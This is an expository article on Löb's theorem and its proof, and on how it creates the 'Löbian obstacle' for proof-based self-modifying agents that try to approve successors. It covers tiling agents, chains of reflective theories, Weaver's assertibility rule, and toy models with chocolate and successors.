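# Löb's theorem and the limits of self-trust: self-modifying agents, successors and agents that reason about each other

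## Why can't a formal system prove that its own proofs can be trusted?

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about what a system of axioms can prove about its own proofs. Martin Löb, a logician at the University of Leeds, published it in 1955 in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*. Suppose a system proves the statement "if this system contains a proof of φ, then φ", where φ is some mathematical claim. Löb showed that the system then proves φ itself. So if a system cannot prove a claim, it also cannot prove that a proof of the claim would be reliable.

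The theorem makes little difference to everyday mathematics, where nobody needs a system to prove its own reliability, but it matters a good deal for an idealised agent that acts only on proofs and must decide whether to build, or become, another agent that reasons the same way. It also explains how two programs that read each other's code can cooperate.

### Formal theories and the provability box

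A formal theory is a fixed list of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms describe zero, addition, multiplication and the successor operation, which takes each number to the next. Two of them are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′, where the dash marks the successor. Since 1 is 0′ and 2 is 1′, it follows that 1 + 1 = 1 + 0′ = (1 + 0)′ = 1′ = 2.

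PA also has the principle of induction. If 0 has a property, and the successor of each number with that property also has it, then every number has it. Induction supplies infinitely many axioms, one for each property that the language of arithmetic can express, but checking whether a sentence is one of them is mechanical, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes. Checking a proof is therefore mechanical too, though finding one may be very hard.

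PA is about numbers, and proofs are strings of symbols. In 1931 Kurt Gödel connected the two by giving each symbol a number, combining the numbers in a sentence into a single number, and doing the same for sequences of sentences. Every sentence and every proof therefore has a number, called its code, much as every file on a computer amounts to one long binary number. Operations on sentences become operations on numbers. For instance, an arithmetical function turns the code of any sentence into the code of its negation. There is also a formula Proof(p, x) that holds exactly when p is the code of a PA proof of the sentence with code x. For any two particular numbers, PA can settle by calculation whether the formula holds.

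The provability box is defined using this formula, with □φ abbreviating "there is a number p such that Proof(p, the code of φ)". It is a sentence of arithmetic, which claims that a number with a certain complicated property exists. It is easy to confuse with PA ⊢ φ, logicians' notation for "PA proves φ". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains that PA ⊢ φ is an assertion people make about PA from outside, whereas □φ is a sentence that can occur as a line in a PA proof. Much of what follows depends on how far the two can differ.

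### Consistency and soundness

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Logicians write ⊥ for some fixed absurdity, usually 0 = 1 in arithmetic, so the sentence ¬□⊥ ("there is no proof of 0 = 1") expresses PA's consistency in PA's own language. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound theory must be consistent, because 0 = 1 is false, but a consistent theory may be unsound. For example, adding □⊥ to PA as an axiom gives a theory that proves something false, namely that PA is inconsistent. Yet if PA is consistent, so is the new theory, by a theorem of Gödel's discussed below.

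A single sentence can express consistency. Soundness is harder to express, because Alfred Tarski showed that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the codes of the true arithmetical sentences. The language does allow a list of sentences of the form □φ → φ, one for each sentence φ. This list is the soundness schema, which logicians usually call the local reflection principle.

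PA proves some of its entries but not others. If φ is 1 + 1 = 2, PA proves the entry trivially, because it proves 1 + 1 = 2 and any implication with a proved conclusion follows. If φ is ⊥, the entry is □⊥ → ⊥, which is another way of writing ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. Another entry concerns Goodstein's theorem, which is about certain sequences of whole numbers that can grow enormously but always eventually reach 0. Mathematicians have proved the theorem with tools stronger than PA, and Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove it. The entry "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds" is true because its conclusion is true, but Löb's theorem implies that PA does not prove the entry.

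There is a short and convincing argument that PA is sound. Its axioms are true, and its rules lead from truths only to truths, so by induction on the length of the proof every theorem is true. PA has induction but cannot carry out this argument, because its induction covers only properties that the language of arithmetic can express, and by Tarski's result "is a true sentence" is not among them. This rules out one way of proving the soundness schema in PA, and Löb's theorem shows that no other argument in PA can prove all instances of the schema either.

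### Three conditions and a self-referring sentence

Let T be any formal theory that contains enough arithmetic, and let □ be its provability box. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on three facts about the box, known as the derivability conditions:

- D1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- D2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because a proof of φ has a particular number as its code, and T can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. D2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ, followed by a proof of φ and then the line ψ, is a proof of ψ. D3 is the reasoning behind D1, carried out inside T as a general fact about numbers, and it takes the most work to establish. D1 applies only where T has proved φ, so it differs from the implication φ → □φ, which is false when φ is true but T cannot prove it.

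David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used a clumsier set of conditions in 1939, and Löb listed five. Halbach and Visser note in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014) that the argument needs only these three.

The other ingredient is the diagonal lemma. For any formula C(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence B such that T proves "B if and only if C holds of the code of B". In effect B ascribes the property C to itself. Löb's paper builds the sentence it needs by substitution, in a few lines. Let s(k, l) be the code of the expression that results from taking the expression with code k and writing the number l in place of its variable a. Now consider the formula

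"if the sentence with code s(a, a) is provable, then φ".

This formula has a code too; call it f. Write f in place of a, and the result is the sentence

"if the sentence with code s(f, f) is provable, then φ".

By the definition of s, the code of this new sentence is s(f, f), so the sentence is about its own provability. If we call it L, then T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading too much into talk of sentences that describe themselves, since in general the lemma guarantees only that the two sides of the equivalence have the same truth value. The proof of Löb's theorem needs only this guarantee.

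### The proof

An argument in ordinary English has the same structure. It uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then, as it says, Santa Claus exists if the sentence is true. We have supposed that it is true, so Santa Claus exists. This conclusion depends on the supposition, but the reasoning proves, without supposing anything, that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That is what the sentence claims, so the sentence is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

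Löb ended his paper with this argument, with an arbitrary claim A in place of the one about Santa Claus, and remarked that it doesn't use the word "not". Haskell Curry had published a similar paradox in 1942. The paradox doesn't arise in PA because arithmetic has no formula for "is true". It does have one for "is provable", and L is the Santa Claus sentence with "provable" in place of "true". Most of the argument still works after this change, but the step from a sentence having the property to the sentence itself fails. "L is true" gives L, while "L is provable" gives only "φ is provable". To get from there to φ, T needs the implication □φ → φ, which is the hypothesis of the theorem.

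So suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Each of the following lines is then a theorem of T.

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. L → (□L → φ), from line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 3 by D2.
5. □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ), by D2.
6. □L → (□□L → □φ), from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → □□L, by D3.
8. □L → □φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. □φ → φ, the hypothesis.
10. □L → φ, from lines 8 and 9.
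11. L, from lines 1 and 10.
12. □L, from line 11 by D1.
13. φ, from lines 10 and 12.

The hypothesis comes in only at line 9. Everything before it holds for any φ whatever, true or false.

Löb's theorem was prompted by a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952, whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable. For such a sentence H, T proves H ↔ □H and therefore □H → H, so by Löb's theorem T proves H. Löb's first draft dealt only with Henkin's case, and a referee suggested the general statement. Halbach and Visser report that the referee was Henkin, who confirmed this to Visser.

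T can also carry out the whole argument internally, so it proves the sentence □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that a simple modal logic built on this sentence captures everything PA proves about its own provability that can be expressed with the box and connectives such as "not" and "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls this the landmark result of the subject. It means that there are no further general laws of this sort that might soften Löb's theorem.

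The proof also applies to notions other than provability, as long as they satisfy the three conditions and the language has sentences like L. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies it to S5, the most common logic of knowledge, which satisfies the conditions and also has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Adding sentences like L to S5 means that the agent knows everything, including falsehoods. Ahrenbach argues against excluding such sentences from a logic of knowledge because people plainly do reason about them, and because game theorists already define common knowledge in a self-referring way. The first reason is better, since the definition of common knowledge is circular in a milder way than L, which places its own provability in the "if" part of an implication.

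### Gödel's second theorem as a special case

When φ is ⊥, the hypothesis becomes T ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥, which is the same as T ⊢ ¬□⊥, and the conclusion becomes T ⊢ ⊥. So no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. This also settles the earlier example. If PA is consistent, so is PA together with □⊥, because otherwise PA would prove ¬□⊥.

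Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second theorem. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2025), in *Feferman's Completeness Theorem*, remark that it is in a sense Gödel's theorem for T + ¬φ, the theory T with the extra axiom ¬φ. Suppose again that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Then T + ¬φ proves ¬□φ, which means that T has no proof of φ. But T has no proof of φ exactly when T + ¬φ is consistent, and this equivalence is simple enough for T itself to prove. So T + ¬φ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T + ¬φ must then be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

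Gödel observed in 1933 that no system containing arithmetic can prove every instance of its soundness schema, □φ → φ, because the instance for ⊥ expresses the system's consistency. This left open whether T could prove □φ → φ for a large class of sentences that are true but unprovable in T. Löb's theorem shows that it can't, because T proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ, in which case the instance adds nothing.

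Löb's theorem also implies that a consistent T cannot prove any sentence φ to be unprovable in T. If T proved ¬□φ, it would also prove □φ → φ, because T proves every implication whose premise it refutes. T would then prove φ by Löb's theorem and □φ by D1, contradicting ¬□φ.

T can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable if provability is defined differently, as J. Barkley Rosser did in 1936. On his definition, a proof of a sentence counts only if no proof with a smaller code proves the sentence's negation. If T is consistent, exactly the same sentences are provable on this definition as on the ordinary one. T has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 with some code n, it can check that no smaller number codes a proof of 0 = 1, and the definition rules out any proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code. But T has still not shown that no ordinary proof of 0 = 1 exists, which is what we wanted to know. Rosser's predicate must also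 violate D2 or D3, since otherwise the argument above would apply to it.

### Particular proofs and proofs in general

It is tempting to conclude that T somehow doubts its own theorems. It does nothing of the kind. Take any sentence φ and any particular number n. Then T proves

Proof(n, the code of φ) → φ.

For each particular number n, T proves that if n codes a proof of φ, then φ holds. If n codes a proof of φ, then T proves φ by that proof, and the implication follows. If n does not code a proof of φ, then T proves by calculation that the premise is false, and the implication again follows.

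The soundness schema, □φ → φ, is stronger. It is equivalent to the claim that for all p, if p codes a proof of φ, then φ, so it covers every proof at once, including those nobody has written down yet. Similarly, an auditor would certify any set of accounts after checking it, but would refuse to certify that all future accounts will be in order.

A formal system can prove every individual case of a claim without proving the general claim. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) defines a restricted consistency statement, which says that no proof of 0 = 1 is smaller than some fixed n. If PA is consistent, it proves this statement for each particular n, by checking the finitely many candidates. It does not prove that the statement holds for all n, because that would be proving its own consistency. The separate proofs can't be combined into one, because there are infinitely many of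 them and a proof is finite.

Even if no ordinary whole number codes a proof of 0 = 1, PA's axioms leave open the possibility that something else does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this through unintended interpretations. Besides the ordinary whole numbers, the axioms also fit structures that contain extra "infinite" elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. In some of these structures, an extra element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", although it corresponds to no proof that anyone could write out, because real proofs are finite. The axioms cannot exclude such elements, so PA cannot prove that nothing codes a proof of 0 = 1.

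Gödel's second theorem limits only what T itself can prove. It does not prevent mathematicians from establishing T's consistency by other means, and they have done so for many theories. Standard set theory, for example, proves that PA is sound.

### Adding the schema: T+1, T+2 and beyond

T cannot prove its soundness schema, but we can add the schema to T as new axioms. Let T+1 be the theory whose axioms are those of T together with every sentence of the form "if φ is provable in T, then φ". T+1 proves that T is consistent, because one of its axioms is "if ⊥ is provable in T, then ⊥". If T is consistent, it cannot prove this itself, so T+1 is strictly stronger.

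But T+1 is also a formal theory, and its provability box, which refers to proofs in T+1, satisfies D1, D2 and D3. Löb's theorem therefore applies to T+1 too, so T+1 proves "if φ is provable in T+1, then φ" only for those φ that it already proves. T+2 proves the full schema for T+1, but proving the schema for T+2 requires T+3. Each theory in the series proves the soundness schemas of all the theories below it, but it can't prove its own if it is consistent.

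Adding everything at once, so that a theory's axioms include its own soundness schema, makes the theory inconsistent. The diagonal lemma lets us define a theory U whose axioms are those of T together with "if φ is provable in U, then φ" for every φ. The definition is circular but legitimate. U then satisfies the hypothesis of Löb's theorem for every sentence, so it proves every sentence, including 0 = 1.

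Going beyond the finite stages does not help either. Pooling the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on gives a single theory, usually called T+ω, which also fails to prove its own schema. That schema first becomes provable in T+(ω+1). Alan Turing introduced progressions of this kind in 1939, and Solomon Feferman took them much further in 1962. Turing found that for any true sentence saying that all numbers pass some mechanical test, the stages up to ω+1 can be described so that the final theory proves the sentence. But as Pakhomov and colleagues explain, his proof uses specially engineered definitions of the theories' axioms, and one must already know that the sentence is true to know that these definitions pick out the intended theories, so the result does not provide a way to discover truths.

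Feferman replaced the soundness schema with a stronger one, called uniform reflection, which covers formulas with a variable: for every number x, if φ(x) is provable, then φ(x). PA can prove Goodstein's theorem with the uniform schema but not with the plain one. Feferman showed that every true sentence of arithmetic can be proved by repeating the uniform step far enough along suitably chosen descriptions, though his proof relies on the same kind of engineered definition.

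If the axioms of T are true, then so is every theory in the progression, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* notes, though proving this requires a theory stronger than T. In *Reflecting on incompleteness*, Feferman went further and described the larger systems as ones "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". This is a claim about what someone who accepts T is entitled to believe, and no theorem about provability can settle it.

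## Why can't an agent approve a successor that reasons as it does?

A mathematician who accepts PA can also accept that PA is sound, whether or not anyone can justify that further step. An agent that acts only on proofs in a fixed theory can't act on such a belief unless the theory proves it. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that the obvious argument for approving a successor fails when the successor also acts only on proofs in the same theory. They called this the Löbian obstacle.

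A successor may be a separate machine or the agent itself after rewriting its own program. "Tiling" refers to the pattern Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted, in which an agent approves another of the same design, which approves a third, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

The first agent, A1, has a goal, and the world has a default state in which nothing important has happened. An act is safe if it achieves the goal or leaves the world in the default state. A1 performs an act only if it has found a proof in T that the act is safe, and otherwise does nothing. It doesn't have to perform every act it has proved safe.

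A1 can build another agent, A0, with the same theory and the same rule. (The numbers run downwards because the simplest way round the obstacle gives each successor a weaker theory.) A1 may build A0 only if it can prove that doing so is safe.

Proof is a very demanding standard, and Yudkowsky explained why he chose it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the paper. An agent may improve itself many times, and small independent risks add up. If each of 1,000 modifications has a separate 0.1% chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves such a risk every time. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, even the thousandth proof adds no new risk.

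Yudkowsky conceded that the model is very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared it to describing a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Nobody could build that machine, but a person who couldn't describe it would be confused about chess.

Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the certainty is illusory. An agent that proves things about its surroundings must first assume how probable various surroundings are, and its proofs are no more reliable than those assumptions. The objection is fair for acts in the outside world but weaker for an agent inspecting a program on a computer chip, which behaves almost deterministically. It also does not remove the Löbian obstacle, which arises even if A1 knows everything relevant about its surroundings and about A0's code.

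### The step that fails

Let b be any act that A0 might perform. A1 would like to reason as follows.

1. If A1 builds A0, then A0 performs b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So if A1 builds A0, then A0 performs b only if b is safe.

A1 can establish line 1 by reading A0's code. It might find, for example, that A0's motors stay locked until a proof checker accepts a proof. Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. Since b could be any act, line 3 means everything A0 does will be safe. If A0 does nothing, the default state remains. Either way, building A0 is safe, and A1's rule permits it.

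The problem is line 2, which moves from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe". This step is an instance of the soundness schema for T, and A1 has to prove it in T. By Löb's theorem, T proves the instance only if T already proves that b is safe. A1 can therefore prove line 2 only for the acts that it can prove safe without A0's help. The remaining acts include every act that would be a disaster.

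(If A0 has only finitely many possible acts, A1 needs finitely many entries of the schema. If there is no limit to what A0 might do, A1 needs the uniform version, in which b is a variable, and that is at least as hard to come by.)

If T is sound, line 2 is true for every b, and A0 will never do anything unsafe. People who believe that T is sound can see this, but A1 can't prove it. Adding line 2 to A1's theory as an axiom about that same theory would make the theory inconsistent, and A1 could then prove that any act was safe.

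### Two registers

A simple case involves two memory registers, each holding a number. The agent earns 20 points if the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, earns 0 if it leaves the registers in their default state, and loses 1,000 for any other setting.

The answer is 2 and 6, and A1 could easily find it. But suppose A1 considers building A0 to find the numbers instead. A1 reads A0's code and sees that A0 will write two numbers only after proving in T that they have the right sum and product.

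Writing a wrong setting, such as 3 and 5, would lose 1,000 points, because the numbers add up to 8 but multiply to 15. A0 will write them only if T proves that 3 × 5 = 12. T already proves that 3 × 5 is not 12, so it could prove this only if it were inconsistent. To rule out this setting by reasoning about A0's rule, A1 would therefore have to prove in T that T is consistent. A1 can't do this unless T is inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

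This would hardly matter to an agent that weighed probabilities. If A0 were certain to succeed when T is consistent and certain to lose 1,000 points otherwise, building A0 would be worthwhile on average whenever the chance that T is inconsistent was below about 2%. Few mathematicians would put the chance that PA is inconsistent anywhere near that high. But A1 acts only when it has a proof, so it can't discount a possibility for being unlikely.

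### Why A1 can't check everything in advance

In this small example, A1 could instead run A0's program step by step, see that it ends by writing 2 and 6, and check that those numbers are right. T can verify the result of any finished calculation, so A1 could prove that building A0 is safe without using line 2. But A1 would then have done all of A0's work and would have no reason to build it.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate the general problem with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't check its moves beforehand because they didn't know which positions would come up. They also couldn't pick moves as good as Deep Blue's, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. Their confidence came from the general fact that the program searched for moves that lead to winning positions.

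The Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is the requirement that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular thoughts and actions. In the formal model, this means A1's argument may refer to "every act b that A0 performs" but may not depend on knowing which acts those will be. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduced a paper on the subject by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that an agent that could predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart as the successor.

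Fallenstein and Soares argue that expected-utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, violates this principle. An ideal maximiser compares its options by working out the consequences of each, and the consequences of building A0 include everything A0 goes on to do. A short proof, by contrast, can cover infinitely many cases without listing them, so Fallenstein and Soares used proofs as their model of abstract reasoning, although they thought it unlikely that real agents would rely on proofs alone.

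A1 could instead check each of A0's proofs as A0 produces it, since A1 can accept any particular proof it has in front of it. The mathematician Nik Weaver restates the problem in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), where he imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant reports that it has proved a certain sentence. The machine knows that the assistant uses the same theory and makes no mistakes, but it still has to check the whole proof line by line before it can act, even though it knows how the check will turn out.

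A1 can check an assistant's proofs, though doing so is tedious. This doesn't work for a successor that acts independently, because A1 must decide whether to build A0 before A0 has proved anything. If A0 is A1's own later self, A1 also won't be there to check the proofs.

### Successors with weaker theories

A1 can approve A0 by the argument above if A0 uses a weaker theory. Suppose A1 uses T+1, which has the soundness schema for T among its axioms, and A0 uses T. Line 2 is then an axiom of A1's theory, so A1 can build A0. But A0 can't use the same argument to build another agent that uses T. If the first agent uses T+100 instead, there can be 100 handovers, each to an agent with the next weaker theory, before the theory is down to T.

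An agent that starts further up the series still gets only finitely many handovers. Logicians continue the series past all the whole numbers with ordinals, which extend counting into the infinite. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on, and after all of those comes ω+ω. An agent with the theory T+ω can prove the soundness schema of T+n for every whole number n. But it must give its successor a particular theory, and if it chooses T+1,000,000, only a million handovers remain. An agent that starts with T+(ω+ω) must move down to some T+(ω+k), where k is a whole number. After at most k further steps its descendants reach T+ω, where they too must choose a whole number.

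The first agent can make the chain as long as it likes, but the chain always ends, wherever the agent starts, because no sequence of ordinals can go down forever. Weakening the theory at each step doesn't by itself force the chain to end. A 2013 report by Fallenstein, listed among MIRI's publications, is about an infinite descending sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. Such sequences belong with the repairs in the next section.

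Long before the chain ends, the later agents can prove less than the earlier ones. For example, an agent with the uniform schema for PA can prove Goodstein's theorem, which says that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. An agent that uses PA alone can prove this for any particular starting number, but can't prove that it holds for all of them. Suppose someone offers both agents a machine that takes any number, works through its Goodstein sequence, and switches itself off at 0. Only the first agent can prove that the machine will always switch off, so if safety depends on this, the second must turn the machine down.

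This is a strange outcome for agents that are supposed to improve themselves. Even if each agent has a faster computer and a better search procedure than the one before, the first could approve some acts that the last could not, however long it searched.

### Four requirements

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted more from a solution than a way past one handover. Their paper sets out four desiderata:

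- Indefinite tiling: agents can go on approving successors of the same design without end, and their mathematical strength never falls below some fixed level.
- Coherent quantified belief: if an agent believes that it can prove φ(n) for every number n, then it also believes that φ(n) holds for every n.
- Reflective trust: an agent that knows it can prove something can act on it, without first writing out the proof.
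- Naturalistic trust: an agent can rely on other reasoners in its environment when it knows that they reason correctly.

The machine with the assistant lacks naturalistic trust. Weaver illustrates reflective trust with a machine that has a short proof that a proof of A exists, where the proof of A is astronomically long. The machine has established that it could prove A given enough time, but it isn't allowed to act on A until it has proved it.

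A small change to the rule handles both cases. Under the new rule, a proof of □A permits any act that a proof of A would permit. The machine still can't infer A from □A, but it no longer needs that inference in order to act.

This change doesn't help with coherent quantified belief. Goodstein's theorem, which states that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, is an example. PA proves that, for every n, it can prove that the sequence starting from n reaches 0, but it doesn't prove the theorem itself.

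Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the relevant kind can satisfy this requirement as it stands. Let A(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T. The following argument works inside T for any n. If n does not code such a proof, a calculation confirms this, so T proves A(n). If n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). So T proves that, for every n, A(n) is provable in T. If T satisfied the requirement, it would also prove that A(n) holds for every n, and would therefore prove its own consistency.

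Weaver preserves the intent of the requirement by changing what permits an act. He adds a new predicate to the theory, "is assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect justification. The enlarged theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, but it has no general principle that what is assertible is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. He then adds a rule that if A permits an act, so does "A is assertible". When the agent proves that it can prove A(n) for every n, it can conclude that "A(n) for every n" is assertible, and it may act on that.

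The rule also covers a case Weaver discusses, in which an agent has proved "A or □A" but has not proved either half. Either half would permit the act, so the agent should be able to act, but under the simpler change it can't.

Weaver points out that all of this concerns an agent deciding on its own actions. Delegation is harder because the first agent must vouch in advance for every judgement the second will make. Weaver also offers a construction for delegation, but he calls it nonstandard and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

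### What the result rules out

Löb's theorem shows that A1 can't prove, in T, that whatever T proves to be safe is safe. This blocks one argument for building A0, but A1 might still have a good reason to build it, and a proof-based agent might even be able to approve a copy of itself. The obstacle depends on several premises, and the proposed answers differ in which one they drop.

One premise of the argument is that A1 acts only on proof. Agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements drop this premise, and later sections consider what they gain. Another premise is that A0 uses the same theory as A1. The chain of weaker theories drops this one, as does one of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two constructions, which uses an infinite sequence of different theories. A third premise is the Vingean principle, which A1 abandons if it simulates A0 or checks each of A0's proofs. Weaver's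 simplest suggestion for self-modifying machines comes close to this by letting the second agent think but not act, so that every act still needs the first agent's approval.

The remaining premise is that trust must come from the soundness schema. Weaver's rule about assertible sentences does not rely on this premise, and neither does the other construction in the 2013 paper, which replaces the schema with a weaker one.

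Ahrenbach questions a more basic assumption, that belief obeys the conditions Löb's proof uses. In his logic an agent never believes both a claim and its negation, but it can believe something without believing that it believes it. This removes the counterpart of D3, so Löb's theorem can no longer be derived. The logic may suit a looser notion of belief, such as a person's, but it doesn't help A1, whose beliefs are whatever T proves. For A1, D3 is a fact of arithmetic that a designer can't leave out.

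*A simple model of the loebstacle* describes a game in which the details matter a great deal. A series of agents, all using PA, take turns. Agent n can quit for a payoff of 0, explode for −10, or continue, which earns 1/2ⁿ plus the next agent's payoff. The best outcome is for every agent to continue. Each agent goes through a list of acts paired with payoffs, from highest payoff to lowest, and takes the first act that PA proves will earn at least the listed payoff.

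Suppose the next agent's list begins with exploding, paired with a payoff above −10. PA would have to be inconsistent to prove that exploding yields this payoff, so the next agent won't explode. But the current agent can't prove that PA is consistent. It therefore can't prove that continuing is better than quitting, and it quits.

Now suppose that every agent's list begins with continuing, paired with a payoff slightly below what the agent would earn if everyone continued. If PA proves that all the agents continue, then it also proves that continuing yields at least the listed payoff, so each agent's first search succeeds and the agent continues. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that all the agents continue, then they all continue". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they all continue. Löb's theorem blocked trust in the first case, and the only difference here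 is the order in which the agents consider their options.

### Chocolate and successors

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017), a forum post by cousin_it, gives a simpler model that separates the general problem from the particular argument that fails. A program X must answer either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so do all the successors it accepts, all the successors they accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. X can find out whether PA proves any given sentence.

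X can win easily by accepting no successors, or only exact copies of itself. But then X can never be improved, because it rejects any change to its code, even a harmless one.

A more flexible X says yes to chocolate and accepts Y whenever PA proves that Y is a winner. If PA is sound, this X is a winner, but it doesn't accept itself. Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. If PA proved that X is a winner, it would also prove that X doesn't accept Y. It would then prove that PA has no proof that Y is a winner. But the previous section showed that if PA is consistent, it can't prove any sentence unprovable in PA.

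If X accepts Y whenever PA proves the sentence "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", then X accepts itself, but it also accepts every other program, including those that refuse chocolate. Call the sentence S. If PA proves S, then X accepts Y, and by the definition of a winner, Y is a winner if X is, so S is true. PA can prove that S is true if PA proves S, so by Löb's theorem PA proves S, whatever Y is.

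The post's solution counts the steps to a loss. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X now accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts itself, because no program can lose in fewer steps than itself. The Löbian argument no longer works, because if X accepts Y and Y loses in n steps, it follows only that X loses in at most n + 1 steps, so Y could still lose one step sooner than X.

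This X is also a winner if PA is sound. It can't lose in one step, because it says yes to chocolate. Therefore no successor it accepts can lose in one step, so X can't lose in two steps. Then no successor it accepts can lose in two steps either, and so on. People who believe that PA is sound can conclude that X was good to begin with, but X itself proves only that its successor is no worse than it is.

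James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) instead changes the definition of "good". A program is good if it accepts chocolate and if, for every successor it accepts, there is a proof that the successor is good in this same sense. Payor's program accepts chocolate, and it accepts a successor exactly when it finds a proof that the successor is good. T can trivially prove that this program is good, because the definition only requires that such proofs exist, and T never has to conclude that the successors really are good. The program therefore accepts itself.

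Payor notes that the idea is at least 13 years old and calls the method brittle. His program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, instead of looking for a proof of goodness directly. To accept this successor, T would have to infer □φ from □□φ, where φ says that some further program is good. That inference is another instance of the soundness schema.

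## Can trust be handed down forever without weakening the mathematics?

Agents that hand each successor a weaker theory from the series T+1, T+2 and so on must eventually run out of theories. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper contains two constructions that avoid this. Herreshoff's gives each agent a new theory from a sequence that never ends, while Fallenstein's, from 2012, gives all the agents the same theory. Both keep ordinary arithmetic intact, unlike the theories of the logician Dan Willard, which can prove their own consistency only because they don't assume that every two numbers have a product.

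### An endless sequence of theories

The simplest idea is an infinite sequence of theories N0, N1, N2, ..., each consisting of PA and the soundness schema for the next. For example, N0 has the axiom "if φ is provable in N1, then φ" for every sentence φ. None of the theories has its own soundness schema, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly. An agent with N0 could approve a successor with N1, which could approve one with N2, and so on.

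All these theories are inconsistent. They follow a single pattern, so raising every index by one turns a proof in N0 into a proof in N1. N0 can prove this in general, so it proves that if 0 = 1 is provable in N0, then 0 = 1 is also provable in N1. N0 also has the axiom "if 0 = 1 is provable in N1, then 0 = 1". Together, these let N0 prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

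Raising the indices takes some care, because a proof may also refer to the theories through code numbers. Another argument avoids this difficulty by adding an axiom B to PA, where B is the sentence "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent".

1. Suppose B is true, so that some theory Nk is consistent.
2. Nk proves that the next theory is consistent, so Nk proves B.
3. Nk also contains PA. Since Nk is consistent, PA + B is consistent too.
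4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so PA + B proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA + B is inconsistent, which means that PA refutes B.
5. But N0 proves that N1 is consistent, so it proves B. As N0 contains PA, it also refutes B.

The same goes for N1, N2 and the rest. The argument needs each theory to prove only that the next one is consistent, so replacing the soundness schema with a bare statement of consistency wouldn't help. It also needs PA to be able to prove that the pattern continues for every k, and Herreshoff's repair takes this ability away.

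### Herreshoff's condition

The repair uses ZF, a standard set theory much stronger than PA. Call the new theories W0, W1, W2 and so on. Wn consists of PA and, for every φ, the axiom

"if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and φ is provable in W(n+1), then φ".

If ZF is consistent, the condition about n holds for every number, and PA can confirm it for any particular number by calculation. W0 proves the condition for 0, and from that it proves the full soundness schema for W1. W1 likewise proves the condition for 1 and then the schema for W2. An agent using any of these theories can therefore approve a successor using the next one, by the argument that A1 couldn't complete for A0.

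PA can't prove that the condition holds for all n, since that would amount to proving that ZF is consistent. This is why we can no longer raise the indices. A proof might rely on the fact that 7 doesn't code a contradiction, and after the shift it would need the same fact about 8. PA can check any such case but can't prove that every check will succeed.

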